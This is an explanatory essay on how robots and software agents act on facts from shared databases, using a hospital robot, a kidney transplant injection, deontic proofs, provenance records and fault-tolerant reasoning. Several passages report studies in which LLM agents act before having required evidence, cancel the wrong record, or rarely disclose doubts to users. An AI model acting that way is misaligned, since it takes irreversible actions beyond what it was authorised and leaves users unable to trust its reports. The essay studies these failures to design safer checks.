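# Robots that act on facts from shared databases: how they get the facts, and how to trust and check them

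## The hospital example and the basic terms

Robots act on information from their own sensors, such as a camera image, the force on a gripper or the pressure in an infusion line. They also act on records that people or other programs have written, such as a map, a stock list or a patient's file. A warehouse robot may drive to shelf 14 because the stock system lists a box there, without having seen the box. If the entry is wrong, the robot wastes a trip. In a hospital, a wrong entry can injure someone, and the robot at the bedside may have no sensor that could detect the error, because some facts, such as whether a patient is on a transplant list, can't be seen by a camera.

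An early example of the problem appears, almost by accident, in a paper about ethics. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that people choose an ethical code and write it in a deontic logic (a logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden). The robot then performs only actions that it can prove permissible. They illustrate the method with a hospital ward at night.

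### The intensive-care scenario

The story is set in 2020, then fourteen years away. Teams of robots and software agents deliver much of the health care. The robots do the physical work, from injections to surgery, while the software agents manage the data and reason over it. Two robots, R1 and R2, work the night shift in an intensive-care unit. R1 looks after H1, a trauma patient whom the staff expect to wean off life support as she regains strength. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but extreme pain and is on very expensive pain medication.

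Each robot could take one harmful action. R2 could delay H2's medication to save money for a hospital that is short of funds. R1 could end H1's life support, without human authorisation, to secure organs for five people on waiting lists who will die fairly soon without them. Some versions of act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, would approve of ending H1's life support to save the five. Bringsjord and colleagues chose the case for that reason, because they want a robot that refuses to do so.

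R1 has never met the five but "knows" about them. Bringsjord and colleagues explain how only in a parenthesis: the robots "have access to all such databases", because "their cousins — the so-called softbots — are managing the relevant data". They never ask whether the databases are right. They close with three difficulties for their method, none of which is wrong data: humans who fail in their own obligations, the slowness of machine proof, and settings for which nobody can write down an ethical code. In the slides for a talk on the same scenario, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) left out the waiting lists and the databases, and the argument worked just as well.

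It ran just as well because the proof doesn't use the waiting list, which appears in none of the formulas for the two robots. The harsh ethical code obliges R1 to end H1's life support, and the benevolent code obliges R1 not to. The five patients appear only in the prose around the formulas.

The general method does have a place for facts of this sort, though. Bringsjord and colleagues keep the ethical code separate from a set of formulas that describe the robot's particular surroundings, such as the hospital's floor plan. "Five people are waiting for organs" would have to go in that set too. A floor plan changes every few years and a robot can check it by driving down the corridor, but a waiting list can change overnight, and R1 can check it only through the programs that maintain it.

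### What the terms mean

The 2006 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues uses "robot" as shorthand for any artificial agent, and the version printed in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* adds "embodied or not". Whether an agent has a body matters for a question about data, so narrower terms are better. A *robot* is an artificial agent with a body, which carries out physical actions. A *softbot* is a software agent without a body, and the softbots here maintain a database and answer questions about it. Only the robot can touch the patient and so cause harm, but all its information comes from the softbot, which holds the records.

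A *shared database* is a store of facts that several agents read and at least one agent writes. In the scenario, the waiting lists are an example, since softbots write them and R1 and R2 read them. A *report* is a statement that one agent gives another as true, either directly or through a shared database, so a row in a table is as much a report as a spoken message is. Calling the contents of a database "reports", rather than "facts" as people tend to, is a reminder that they can be false.

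*Provenance* is the record of who entered a fact, when, from what source, and how it was processed. For one of the five patients, it might show that a transplant coordinator entered the name on 3 March from a clinic letter and that a program merged the entry into the regional list that night. In the story, R1 has only the conclusion that five people will die, without any provenance.

*Independent sources* are sources whose errors do not have a common cause. R1 and R2 both "know" about the five, but they read the same databases, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than either one's report alone. If two softbots compute their answers from the same faulty table, they will agree and both be wrong. A waiting list and a nurse who telephoned the patient this morning are more independent, unless the nurse is only repeating what the list says.

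### Two questions that the scenario runs together

R1's supposed knowledge raises the question of whether the report is true and the separate question of whether the action would be permissible if it were. The scenario assumes the report is true so that the reader can concentrate on permissibility.

Suppose that R1 follows the harsh code, and that the list is out of date because two of the five people have died and a third received an organ last week. R1 then kills H1 for the sake of two people. A utilitarian who endorsed the original exchange would have to weigh it again, and if all five entries were false, killing H1 would save none of them. The report also combines different kinds of claims. A person's presence on the list is a matter of record, but the claim that she will soon die without an organ is a medical forecast. It is a further claim that H1's organs would suit her, and the story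 gives no information about that. A database could be accurate about the list without establishing either of the other two claims.

Under the benevolent code, R1 leaves the life support on whether five people are waiting or nobody is, so a false entry about who is waiting does no damage. This protection covers only actions that the code forbids whatever the facts are. Much of what a hospital robot would do depends on the facts. An injection, for example, is right if the patient needs it and harmful if he does not. In such cases, a robot can correctly follow a faultless ethical code and still hurt someone because of a wrong entry.

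### Robot R, softbot S and patient P

An invented case shows this more clearly than the scenario with H1. Patient P is waiting for a kidney. Softbot S maintains the hospital's database of organ offers, and robot R gives injections on P's ward. One night S sends R a report that the hospital has accepted a kidney for P. If the report is true, R should give P a drug that suppresses his immune system before surgery, so that his body is less likely to attack the new organ. If the report is false, the drug harms P without helping him. The ethics are easy here because the injection is ordinary care if a kidney is coming and plainly wrong if not, so the only open question is whether the report is true.

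The drug's real counterpart is basiliximab, an antibody that blocks a receptor on the white blood cells involved in rejection. The British prescribing information, emc's *Simulect 20mg powder for solution for injection or infusion*, sets the adult dose at 20 mg within the two hours before surgery and another 20 mg four days after it. In two trials of 722 patients in total, 31% of those on the drug had an episode of acute rejection within six months, compared with 45% of those on placebo, although about the same number of kidneys failed in each group over the first year. R therefore cannot keep P safe simply by never injecting him.

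But staff must not give the drug unless it is "absolutely certain" that the patient will receive the graft and the other immunosuppressants that go with it. EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, repeats this rule in its summary for the public. edren's *Basiliximab (Simulect)*, a page in a renal unit's handbook, repeats it for whoever prepares the first dose.

The reasons for such a strict rule fit P's situation closely. Some patients have had severe allergic reactions within a day of receiving the drug, including heart and respiratory failure, and this can happen on first exposure. Other patients receive the drug and then stop the accompanying immunosuppressants early, for instance because the surgeons abandoned the transplant. According to emc, evidence is accumulating that these patients run a higher risk of an allergic reaction, and some of them reacted when they received the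 drug again for a later transplant. If S is wrong, the injection does nothing for P tonight and may make the same drug dangerous for him when a kidney does come. R cannot undo the injection, since the receptor usually stays blocked for four to six weeks. The size of the risk is unclear because emc gives no rate for it. The trials found infections about equally common with the drug and with placebo, but those patients had all received kidneys and other immunosuppressants, so the comparison is a poor guide to the risk for someone who got the injection and no kidney.

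### From the clinician to the robot

The acceptance has to pass from a clinician to a database, then to S, and then to R before R can act on it. Something can go wrong at each stage, and American transplant records show that some of these failures are common.

When a transplant surgeon accepts an organ offer, the acceptance may be conditional. *Redefining Provisional Yes and the Approach to Organ Offer and Acceptance*, from the United States' national transplant network (OPTN), defines acceptance as pending a review of the organ's anatomy and, for a kidney, a final crossmatch, which tests the recipient's blood for antibodies that would attack the donor's tissue. A surgeon can accept a kidney in good faith and have to withdraw hours later because of the crossmatch result.

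S also could not work out the surgeon's answer from the medical data. UNOS's *Three studies examine offer acceptance practices and the impact of the Offer Filters tool* describes a simulation in which 57 kidney specialists judged ten offers a week for two weeks. Two of the offers were repeated with only the names changed, and about 20% of the specialists changed their decision on each repeat. Whether the hospital has accepted depends on what somebody decided that night, so S has to get the answer from a record of that decision.

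The next stage is the database entry, and the form may have no option that matches what the clinician means. According to OPTN, a hospital that received an electronic offer in 2017 could respond with either "refuse" or "provisional yes". A provisional yes meant that the hospital was interested in accepting the organ or wanted to know more about it. A surgeon determined to get the kidney for P and a colleague who only wanted to see the biopsy would therefore both have entered "provisional yes".

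A provisional yes has since come to mean even less. OPTN (2022) concluded that it no longer served its original purpose, because transplant programmes were overwhelmed by the number of offers they received. In the public comments that OPTN collected, New England Donor Services called the response "meaningless", saying that programmes entered it without evaluating the offer for their patient. The transplant centre at UC San Diego replied that centres often have several offers open at once, and that a thorough review of each is often not feasible when another centre is ahead in the queue. The two disagree about the remedy, but both accounts imply that a provisional yes is not a commitment.

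S then reads the entry. The most likely mistake here is that S reads "provisional yes" and passes on "accepted", which looks like a harmless rewording. Researchers at UNOS analysed the offers and found that hospitals eventually decline about 70% of those they have given a provisional yes. The rate ranged from 59.3% for livers (before a change in the allocation rules) to 95.7% for intestines. For most organs, it was slightly higher for offers that arrived between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., when R is on duty.

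For kidneys alone, a provisional yes is less likely to lead to acceptance. *Transplant Center Provisional Yes Practices for Deceased Donor Kidneys* (Placona, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) used offers from 2015 to 2019 to measure how often a centre took a kidney from a donor after entering a provisional yes for at least one of its patients. The median centre did so for about 20% of such donors, though some centres were below 10% and others above 40%. These rates overstate P's chances, because a centre with several candidates may have taken the kidney for somebody else. A softbot that made this translation would be wrong far more often than right, even though every entry it read correctly recorded the hospital's answer. Its programmer could not look up the proper meanings either, because HRSA, the federal agency responsible for the network, has reported that a working group was still finalising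 a standard definition of an "offer".

The last stage is the message from S to R, which can be true when S sends it and false when R acts on it. Suppose the surgeon accepts the kidney at one in the morning, S reads a correct entry and informs R, and surgery is due at six. At four the crossmatch fails, the surgeon withdraws the acceptance, and a nurse corrects the database within minutes. At half past four R gives the injection, relying on the message from one o'clock. R has acted on a *stale fact*, one that was true when somebody recorded it but is no longer true. The timing of the drug makes this more likely, because the dose is due in the last two hours before the operation and R may learn of the acceptance well before that.

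In all of these cases R receives the same message, that the hospital has accepted a kidney for P. The message contains nothing about the pending crossmatch, the two-button form, S's translation or the time at which S read the entry. If S had also sent the provenance ("provisional yes, on-call coordinator, 00:50"), R would have had some basis for judging how far to rely on the message.

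## Deciding which actions may depend on a database fact

A hospital can decide which of R's actions a message from S can trigger, even though it can't make those messages perfectly reliable. The formal proof in the 2006 paper shows why, under the benevolent code, a waiting-list entry cannot trigger the end of H1's life support, and why P's injection has no such protection.

### The proof in the intensive-care example

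Bringsjord and colleagues use a deontic logic that Horty devised and Murakami axiomatised. Standard deontic logic can express that something ought to be the case, but not who ought to bring it about. This is a serious gap on a ward where two robots care for two patients. Horty's logic has operators for what an agent ought to do and what it does. In a plainer notation than the paper's, ought(R1, X) means that robot R1 ought to see to it that X, and does(R1, X) means that R1 sees to it that X.

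The example has four candidate codes, J, O, J\* and O\*. Each is a conditional statement that if the code holds, then a certain robot has a certain duty.

| Code | R1's duty | R2's duty | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | End H1's life support | None | No |
| O | None | Not delay H2's medication | No |
| J\* | End H1's life support | Delay H2's medication | No |
| O\* | Not end H1's life support | Not delay H2's medication | Yes |

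J\* includes J, and O\* includes O. (The paper's English gloss of J\* gives R1 the duty to delay the medication. The formula gives it to R2, which fits the story.)

The next premises give a grade for each of the four possible nights. The best grade, +!!, is for a night when H1 stays on life support and H2 gets the medication. The grade is − if only R2 misbehaves, −! if only R1 does, and −!! if both do. Bringsjord and colleagues chose symbols over numbers to avoid suggesting a utilitarian calculation.

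They also assume that the robots do their duty, so that ought(R1, X) leads to does(R1, X). Strictly, this assumption covers only "stringent" duties, where a robot ought to see to it that it ought to do something. They take the duties in the codes to be stringent.

A theorem prover can check, for each code, whether the best outcome, the night graded +!!, follows. If O\* holds, O holds too, so R2 ought not to delay the medication. O\* adds that R1 ought not to end the life support. Both robots do their duty, and the best outcome follows. Under O alone the proof fails, because R1 has no duty either way and might end the life support. J and J\* oblige R1 to end it.

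The premises are therefore the codes, the grades, the assumption about duty and the axioms of the logic, and none of them is about a waiting list. Suppose a designer adds the database entry "five people are waiting for organs" as a premise. In this kind of logic a new premise never invalidates an existing proof, so R1 can still prove that it ought not to end H1's life support, whether the entry is true, stale or planted. To prove the opposite, R1 would need a rule connecting waiting lists to life support, and O\* has none.

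The protection can still fail if R1 accepts contradictory premises. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so if R1 loads both "the hospital has accepted a kidney for P" and "the hospital has not accepted a kidney for P", it can prove that it ought to end H1's life support. The program that turns database rows into premises must reject such pairs.

The example's description of the act also has a weakness. Bringsjord and colleagues define the act as ending life support "without human authorization", but their formulas treat it as a single unit. A real robot would have to find out whether anyone had authorised the withdrawal. If it checked a database, a false entry reading "authorised" would take the act outside the prohibition. O\* therefore protects H1 from errors in the waiting list, but not from errors in whatever record R1 uses to recognise the forbidden act.

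### A rule that depends on the database

P's injection needs a rule that depends on the facts. Suppose the hospital adds this rule to its code: if the hospital has accepted a kidney for P, R ought to give P the drug. On the night when the crossmatch fails at four and R still has the message from one o'clock, R can reason as follows.

1. If the hospital has accepted a kidney for P, R ought to give P the drug (from the code).
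2. The hospital has accepted a kidney for P (from S).
3. R ought to give P the drug (from 1 and 2).
4. R may give P the drug, since whatever is obligatory is also permitted.
5. R gives P the drug, since R does its duty.

Each inference is valid, so a proof checker would accept the argument. R also meets the main requirement of the 2006 method, that a robot perform only actions it can prove permissible. But line 2 is false, so P receives an immunosuppressant despite having no transplanted kidney to protect.

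Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing because a program can succeed in every trial and still fail the next time. That is a good reason to prove that R applies its code correctly. But a proof shows only that the conclusion is true if the premises are, so it doesn't show that line 2 is true. Trials on a ward with its real database might have exposed the error sooner. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, which cites the 2006 paper, warns that errors in a robot's perception can defeat even a perfect ethical reasoner.

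A designer can at least make the weak point visible by changing line 2 to "S reports that the hospital has accepted a kidney for P", which is true even when S's report is wrong. Line 3 then follows only if someone adds the premise "if S reports an acceptance, the hospital has accepted". A surgeon can read that premise and object to it.

The 2006 method includes a safeguard that responds to gaps in the data but not to errors. If the automated reasoning fails to reach a verdict, the robot must suspend its behaviour and consult people, who decide whether the action is permissible, forbidden or obligatory. Without line 2, R could prove neither that it ought to give the drug nor that it ought not to, so it would stop and ask. The false entry supplies the premise R needs to reach a verdict, so R doesn't consult anyone.

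Many newer systems lack even this protection against gaps. An LLM agent, a softbot built on a large language model that calls tools such as database queries, can act without a proof. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 43 tasks that each called for one action and made a decisive record unavailable. The three agents they tested acted less often than when the record was available, but still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of completed runs. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference.

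### What R must know before it acts

Moses proved a general result about conditions such as "a kidney is coming". *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) sets it out as the *knowledge of preconditions principle*: if a condition is necessary for an action, the agent must know that the condition holds when it acts. In the technical sense used here, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation in which the agent would have the same information. An agent doesn't need a mind to know something in this sense. A lamp switch in the "on" position knows that the lamp is lit, if the lamp can never burn out. If the lamp can burn out, the switch doesn't know that the lamp is lit, even when it is.

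To prove this, suppose that R gives the drug without knowing that a kidney is coming. Then on some possible night, R has the same information but no kidney is coming. R's information determines what it does, so R gives the drug on that night too. A coming kidney was therefore not a necessary condition for giving the drug. The argument works for any agent whose actions depend only on its information, even if its programmer never thought in terms of knowledge.

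Moses illustrates the drawback with a cash machine that may pay only customers with good credit. Alice has plenty of money, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and refuses her. The bank's rule is about Alice's account, not the information the machine has, but the machine still has to refuse because it would have the same information if her account were empty.

At half past four, R is in the machine's position. Its message from one o'clock would be the same whether the crossmatch had passed or failed. If a coming kidney is a necessary condition, R must not inject on that message, even on nights when the message is true. Moses also distinguishes facts that stay true once they are true. R may well know one such fact, that the surgeon accepted at one o'clock. But the injection depends on the acceptance still standing, which can become false at any moment.

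The same reasoning explains a result about current AI models. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on instructions such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations fitted the name. When the search returned one reservation and a count of two, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never cancelled. When it returned the first match without indicating that there was a second, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs, about as often as when only one reservation existed. The paper proves that no agent can do better without asking somebody if its lookups give the same results whether one reservation matches or two. A more capable model in R would have the same trouble with S's message.

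#### When the source itself may be faulty

So far, S's only fault has been lateness, but S may also malfunction. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) deals with "byzantine" agents, which can fail in any way, including by sending false messages. The mere possibility of such failures prevents every agent from knowing certain elementary facts, such as whether it is itself working correctly. Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019) add in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* that a single faulty agent in a chain of messages, like the one that carries the news about P's kidney, can fabricate evidence for anything.

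Taken literally, the principle would then forbid R from doing anything that depends on S. Kuznets and colleagues conclude that knowledge is too strong a requirement in these systems and replace it with a weaker notion that they call *hope*. *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (2023) defines hope in terms of belief. An agent believes a fact if it knows that, if it is working correctly, the fact holds. Hope adds a second condition, so R can conclude from a message from S only that, if S is working correctly, S believes that the hospital has accepted a kidney. According to *Communication Modalities* (2024), that is exactly the information such a message carries.

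To drop the "if", R needs another reason to trust the report. Kuznets and colleagues cite the well-known rule that R needs f + 1 confirmations when up to f agents may be faulty and all agents communicate with R directly. If one agent may be faulty, R needs two confirmations. But two softbots that share a table are not independent, so a designer who allowed for one fault may have underestimated f.

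A hospital may instead require only that a kidney is very probably on its way when R gives the injection. Zamir and Moses (2020) show in *Probably Approximately Knowing* that, under a mild independence assumption, an agent's average degree of belief in a condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition holds. If the hospital wants a kidney to be coming for 9,999 of every 10,000 injections, R must be at least 99% sure that one is coming for at least 99% of injections.

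A robot can meet an average target and still make bad individual decisions, though. In an example by Zamir and Moses, Alice and Bob should fire together at least 95% of the time when Alice fires. She sends Bob two messages, each with a 10% chance of getting lost, and then fires regardless of his reply. They fire together 99% of the time. Yet in 0.9% of cases, Alice has received Bob's "no" and fires although she is certain that he will not. A robot that met its target in this way could inject P after reading that the crossmatch had failed. R's target should depend on how much harm an error does, and R also needs a rule against acting on any night when its own information is against the action.

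#### Having the information and using it

Moses concludes that engineers must get the necessary information to the agent and also make sure that the agent detects when it has it. LLM agents often fail to detect this. Lin and colleagues tested ten combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 656 invented cases, 98 of them from healthcare. The agents were right in 78% to 98% of cases when they only had to judge a proposed action, but they fully succeeded in only 31% to 61% when they had to look things up and then perform one action. In 37% to 67% of the runs in which they tried to act, they did so before they had the required evidence.

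Once the evidence was in, nine of the ten combinations performed the action itself correctly at least 93% of the time. Lin and colleagues measured what the agents had looked up, not what they relied on, so even these successes don't prove that the evidence caused the action. But the results are a strong reason not to let the model decide whether it has enough evidence to act.

#### What R should do when it does not know

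Conditional rules can also leave out the best action. In the miners puzzle, which philosophers use to discuss this, ten miners are in one of two shafts, flood water is rising, and a rescuer does not know which shaft they are in. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. The rescuer ought to block shaft A if the miners are in A, and shaft B if they are in B. But while he doesn't know, he should block neither, which neither rule recommends. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) models the puzzle in a logic where agents simulate the results of their possible actions before committing to one.

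P's case has the same structure. R ought to inject if a kidney is coming and ought not to if none is. When R can't tell whether one is coming, it should telephone the surgeon. Neither rule mentions this, so a designer who writes only those two rules gives R no reason to call.

### Sorting the robot's actions

Zhao and colleagues' standard for LLM agents carries over well to robots. An agent may act only if each claim behind the action meets one of three tests: the agent has seen that the claim is true, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent has disclosed the doubt while the action can still be undone. For a ward robot that cannot see the relevant facts, this suggests sorting actions by the consequences of acting on a false entry and of waiting for a person.

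| Action | Class | If the entry is false | If R waits for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| End H1's life support to obtain organs | Forbidden whatever the data | H1 dies and nobody may benefit | Nothing changes, as R never does it |
| Fetch P's drug and lay it out | Allowed on data alone | A wasted trip, perhaps a wasted dose | Preparation starts late |
| Hold the injection after a notice of withdrawal | Allowed on data alone | P may miss a drug he needs | P may get a drug he should not have |
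| Give P the injection | Allowed only with human authorisation | P bears the risks without a transplant | No harm until surgery is due, then P may go without |

Some actions should be forbidden whatever the database contains. R can apply an absolute prohibition without a query, so the prohibition works even when the database is down, and an attacker gains nothing by adding names to the waiting list. A utilitarian will object that the five patients may sometimes be real, and that five people will then die if R refuses to act. The reply is that R could not know when the patients were real, and a rule that let it act on the list would also let it act on a false list. This reply is weaker for actions that are often right, such as P's injection. The class of forbidden actions should therefore stay small, and each must be described in terms that R can apply without a database.

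R may fetch the drug on data alone, because it can put the drug back if S is wrong about the kidney. Asking a surgeon's permission for every trip to the pharmacy would waste time and teach staff to approve requests without reading them. However, being able to undo an action only helps if somebody notices that it needs undoing. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older models a tool for reversing their actions, models that had held back acted more. Of the 12 that acted despite a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. On P's ward, a nurse who sees the syringe laid out may assume that somebody has confirmed the kidney, so R should label the tray "acceptance not confirmed" as it sets it down.

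A robot should need weaker evidence to stop an action than to start one. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026), a test environment for language models, includes this rule. Under its correct policy, the agent obeys a stop or a revoked permission even if the source is weakly authenticated, but never accepts an extension of its powers on such evidence. For R, a doubtful notice that the surgeon has withdrawn is therefore enough to hold the injection. R should also call someone at once, because the notice may be false and P could then go into surgery without the drug.

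**Allowed only with human authorisation.** The injection belongs here because R can't undo it and a person can find out things that R can't. If R had asked at half past four, the surgeon who withdrew at four would have answered "no", and P would have been safe. Asking causes delay, but R can ask as soon as the two-hour window opens at four, and a reply at any time before six does P little harm. If everybody who could answer is busy in theatre until six, P may start the operation without the drug's protection against rejection. The risk from waiting is close to nothing for most of the window and then rises steeply, so the hospital should name a second person for R to call well before six.

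General caution also prevents some appropriate actions. Zhao and colleagues tested a line in the prompt that limited models to what the user's words authorised. In older models, it cut wrongful action from 54% to 9% when the search counted a second record. For most models, it also cut action by more than 20 percentage points when only one record existed. A ward robot that asked about everything would lose appropriate actions in the same way, which is a reason to require authorisation only for acts like the injection.

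Abouzahra distinguishes whether a fact is well supported from whether somebody has given permission, a distinction that a signature can blur. In Abouzahra's environment, new evidence cannot restore a revoked permission. On P's ward, it matters more that permission cannot replace evidence, since a clinician's permission at one o'clock doesn't make the crossmatch pass at four. R needs both the permission and current information about the kidney. A coordinator who opens S's screen, sees "accepted" and presses "approve" has supplied only the permission, because the evidence is still S's single entry. If the approval reaches R as another row in S's database, R is again acting on a report, this time a report that permission was given.

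The hospital should enforce the sorting in ordinary software outside the model. Abouzahra tested three small open models on 350 invented scenarios, and they suspended actions in at most 6% of the cases where they should have. In a separate check of 30 scenarios, a script that always proceeded broke the rules in all of them without a gate, and in none when a gate checked each action first. That gate could read the simulator's record of what was true, which a hospital's gate could not do. If the hospital's gate read S's database instead, it would let the false acceptance through. For the injection, it has to wait for an answer directly from the surgical team.

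## Recording facts so that other robots can use them

P's injection has to wait for the surgical team, but R may fetch the drug, or hold a dose, based only on S's database. A nurse who reads "accepted" there can infer some of the missing details from experience, but R can use only what somebody has put in the record or programmed into R.

### What a record has to carry

Different things can have the same name, so a record needs an *identifier*, a code that belongs to one thing only. The agents that cancelled the wrong reservation for Sophia Silva had only a name. P needs a hospital number, and each kidney offer needs its own number. P might get two offers in one night, and withdrawing one shouldn't cancel the other.

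A program that reads the record must also keep track of the identifier, which small language models often fail to do. In *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*, Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026) gave four open models invented reports from robots and sensors about whether a particular thing was in a normal state. Two of the models named the right thing almost every time, but the other two did so in only 69% and 79% of cases. In nearly all the failures, the model named nothing, which is better than naming the wrong thing because ordinary software can reject a blank.

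Records must also link identifiers to each other. In the same test, some sensor readings were relevant only because another entry stated what the sensor measured. When Bezerra and Yamazaki deleted those links, one model's accuracy on the affected scenarios fell by 15.3 percentage points. The format of the links mattered much less, and a plain list did slightly better than a graph on the main score. P's crossmatch also depends on links. The laboratory files its result under a sample number, so R can connect a failed test with P's injection only if a record links that sample to P and to this donor.

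The agents also need an agreed set of terms, which roboticists call an *ontology*. Paulius and Sun (2018) write in *A Survey of Knowledge Representation in Service Robotics* that its purpose is to fix the terms that describe a robot's workspace, in a form that people also understand. For kidney offers, the ontology should have separate terms for "provisional yes", "accepted, crossmatch pending", "accepted, crossmatch passed" and "withdrawn". S can then copy the term from the entry rather than paraphrase it and risk turning a provisional yes into an acceptance.

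Numbers need units. Creatinine, a substance in the blood that shows how well the kidneys are working, might be 1.2 in an American record and 106 in a British one for the same blood, because the first laboratory uses milligrams per decilitre and the second micromoles per litre. Converting records from one system to another can also introduce errors, as happened on the British organ donor register. A clock time needs its offset from universal time, because ten past one happens twice on the October night when British clocks go back.

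Recording only one time for each entry is not enough, either. Suppose the coordinator forgets to enter the one o'clock acceptance until ten past four, after the surgeon has withdrawn. If R sorts entries by when they arrived, the kidney appears to be on its way again. Bezerra and Yamazaki therefore give every report an event time, an arrival time and a marker for the period it describes. Their scheme still counts a late report if it describes the current period, but treats it as stale if it describes an earlier one. Yan, Jia and Yang (2026), in *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI*, ask for something similar. They want a robot team's shared memory to record what was observed, when, by which robot, and how fresh the observation still is. In their example, one robot saw a mug on the dining table ten minutes ago, and a different robot has updated that area since.

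A record can also carry a *confidence*, a number for how likely the claim is to be true. The number means little without its source. Bezerra and Yamazaki combine the two for claims that are either true or false:

effective accuracy = 0.5 + (confidence − 0.5) × reliability of the source

A report with a confidence of 0.9 counts as 0.9 if its source is perfectly reliable, 0.7 if the source has a reliability of 0.5, and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, if the source has a reliability of zero. A robot that receives only the original 0.9 can't tell which of these values to use.

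A fact's source is part of its provenance. This experiment doesn't show that a model reasons better when it can see provenance. When the reports lost their provenance, one model's accuracy on the scenarios about source reliability rose by 20 points, while another measure fell slightly. Bezerra and Yamazaki acknowledge that the test was also confounded, because the same change removed the reliability scores that the correct answers depended on. The stronger reason for keeping provenance is that people need it to trace a false entry to its source.

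### The W3C model of provenance

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general model for recording provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the model, and W3C's *PROV Primer* introduces it with a worked example.

The model has three core types. According to the metadata standards organisation Dublin Core, an *entity* is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with fixed aspects, and an *activity* happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An *agent* is the person, organisation or program responsible for an entity or activity. A few standard relations connect them. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity, and an activity *wasAssociatedWith* an agent.

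The primer's example is a newspaper article called "Crime rises in cities", which the Physiome Project's *SPARC MIS Data Model* includes in machine-readable form. For the article's chart, somebody combined a dataset with a list of regions and plotted the result. A reader who doubts the chart can follow the relations back to check for faults in the drawing, the combination, the dataset or the list.

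The news about P's kidney has a chain of the same kind.

| Entity | Activity that generated it | What the activity used | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's answer, 01:00 | Decision on the offer | The offer and P's file | On-call surgeon |
| Database entry, 01:02 | Data entry | The surgeon's answer, by telephone | On-call coordinator |
| Message to R, 01:03 | Query and translation | The database entry | Softbot S |

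If the database entry reads "provisional yes" and the message reads "accepted", the mistake happened in S's translation. If the entry reads "accepted" but the surgeon does not remember an acceptance, the mistake may have happened during the telephone call. R can also use the chain to check whether two reports are independent or came from the same database entry.

An entity has fixed aspects by definition, so the surgeon's acceptance and later withdrawal are two entities, each with its own agent and time. The nurse who corrects the database at four should therefore add an entry and leave the old one in place. PROV doesn't check any of this. A careless program can fill in the chain wrongly, and somebody who plants a false entry can invent a complete history for it.

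### The record for patient P

Below is a full record for P as S might send it to R. All the details are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record number | 7731, version 1 |
| Patient | Hospital number 4402917 |
| Offer | Offer 58-0316, left kidney |
| Claim | The hospital's answer to this offer |
| Value | Accepted, crossmatch pending |
| Vocabulary | Regional list of offer responses, version 4 |
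| Crossmatch sample | Laboratory number 90417 |
| Donor's creatinine | 106 micromoles per litre |
| Time of decision | 14 March 2026, 01:00, universal time |
| Time of entry | 01:02 |
| Time sent to R | 01:03 |
| Check again by | 04:00, when the crossmatch result is due |
| Confidence | 0.98 that the entry matches the surgeon's answer |
| Basis for the confidence | An audit in which 490 of 500 earlier entries matched |
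| Provenance | On-call surgeon, by telephone to the on-call coordinator, read by S |
| Replaces | No earlier record |

The 98% confidence applies only to the claim that the coordinator entered what the surgeon said. The surgeon's answer was conditional on a crossmatch that nobody had yet done. If S sent only "kidney for P, 0.98", R would mistake the figure for the chance that a kidney is coming.

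The most useful field is "check again by". At half past four, R still has the message from one o'clock, but the record shows that the information needed checking by four. R can work this out from its own clock, even if the network is down. It also needs a rule against acting on expired records. But the field protects P only against changes that somebody foresaw. If the surgeon withdraws at two because the donor's kidney turns out to be damaged, R's copy will still look valid until four.

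When the crossmatch fails, the nurse adds version 2, with the value "withdrawn", the time of the surgeon's decision and the line "replaces version 1". Bezerra and Yamazaki use explicit links like this for corrections. Without the link, R would have two contradictory entries and have to guess that the later one corrects the earlier.

A language model can misread even a complete record. When models were given the reports as a graph or a typed list, their accuracy fell to between 20% and 25% after the third report, where most scenarios introduced the evidence that tested the model's belief, and recovered to between 62% and 81% after the fourth. A robot that acted on a model's answer after the third report would usually have been wrong. The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But R doesn't need a language model to compare a date with a clock or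 follow a "replaces" link, so ordinary software should do both.

### Facts and skills in the early knowledge bases

Robots have shared both facts about the world, such as the position of a door or the state of P's offer, and skills, such as how to grip a syringe. RoboEarth, which Waibel and colleagues presented in 2011 as a "world wide web for robots", stored both. Robots could upload and download maps, object models, and "action recipes", which describe how to carry out a task. A robot new to a building could download the map instead of exploring.

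A fact can become false, as a map does when somebody moves a wall, whereas a skill may not suit the robot that downloads it. Yan and colleagues point out that a wheeled robot's way of recovering from a navigation failure may help another wheeled robot at once, while a grasping routine may help only robots with a similar arm and gripper. They would therefore store each skill with the body it requires, the conditions in which it worked, how many times it was tried and whether anyone has verified it.

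A bad skill is also usually easier to notice than a false fact. A robot that grips badly drops the cup, but R could inject P with perfect technique on the basis of a false record of acceptance, and nothing in the movement of its arm would show the mistake.

Yan and colleagues judged that RoboEarth remained largely a repository. Robots could consult and update it, but it didn't necessarily record what each robot was doing at that moment, how uncertain the robot was or what had recently failed. Those gaps are tolerable for a map of a ward but not for a kidney offer that may last three hours.

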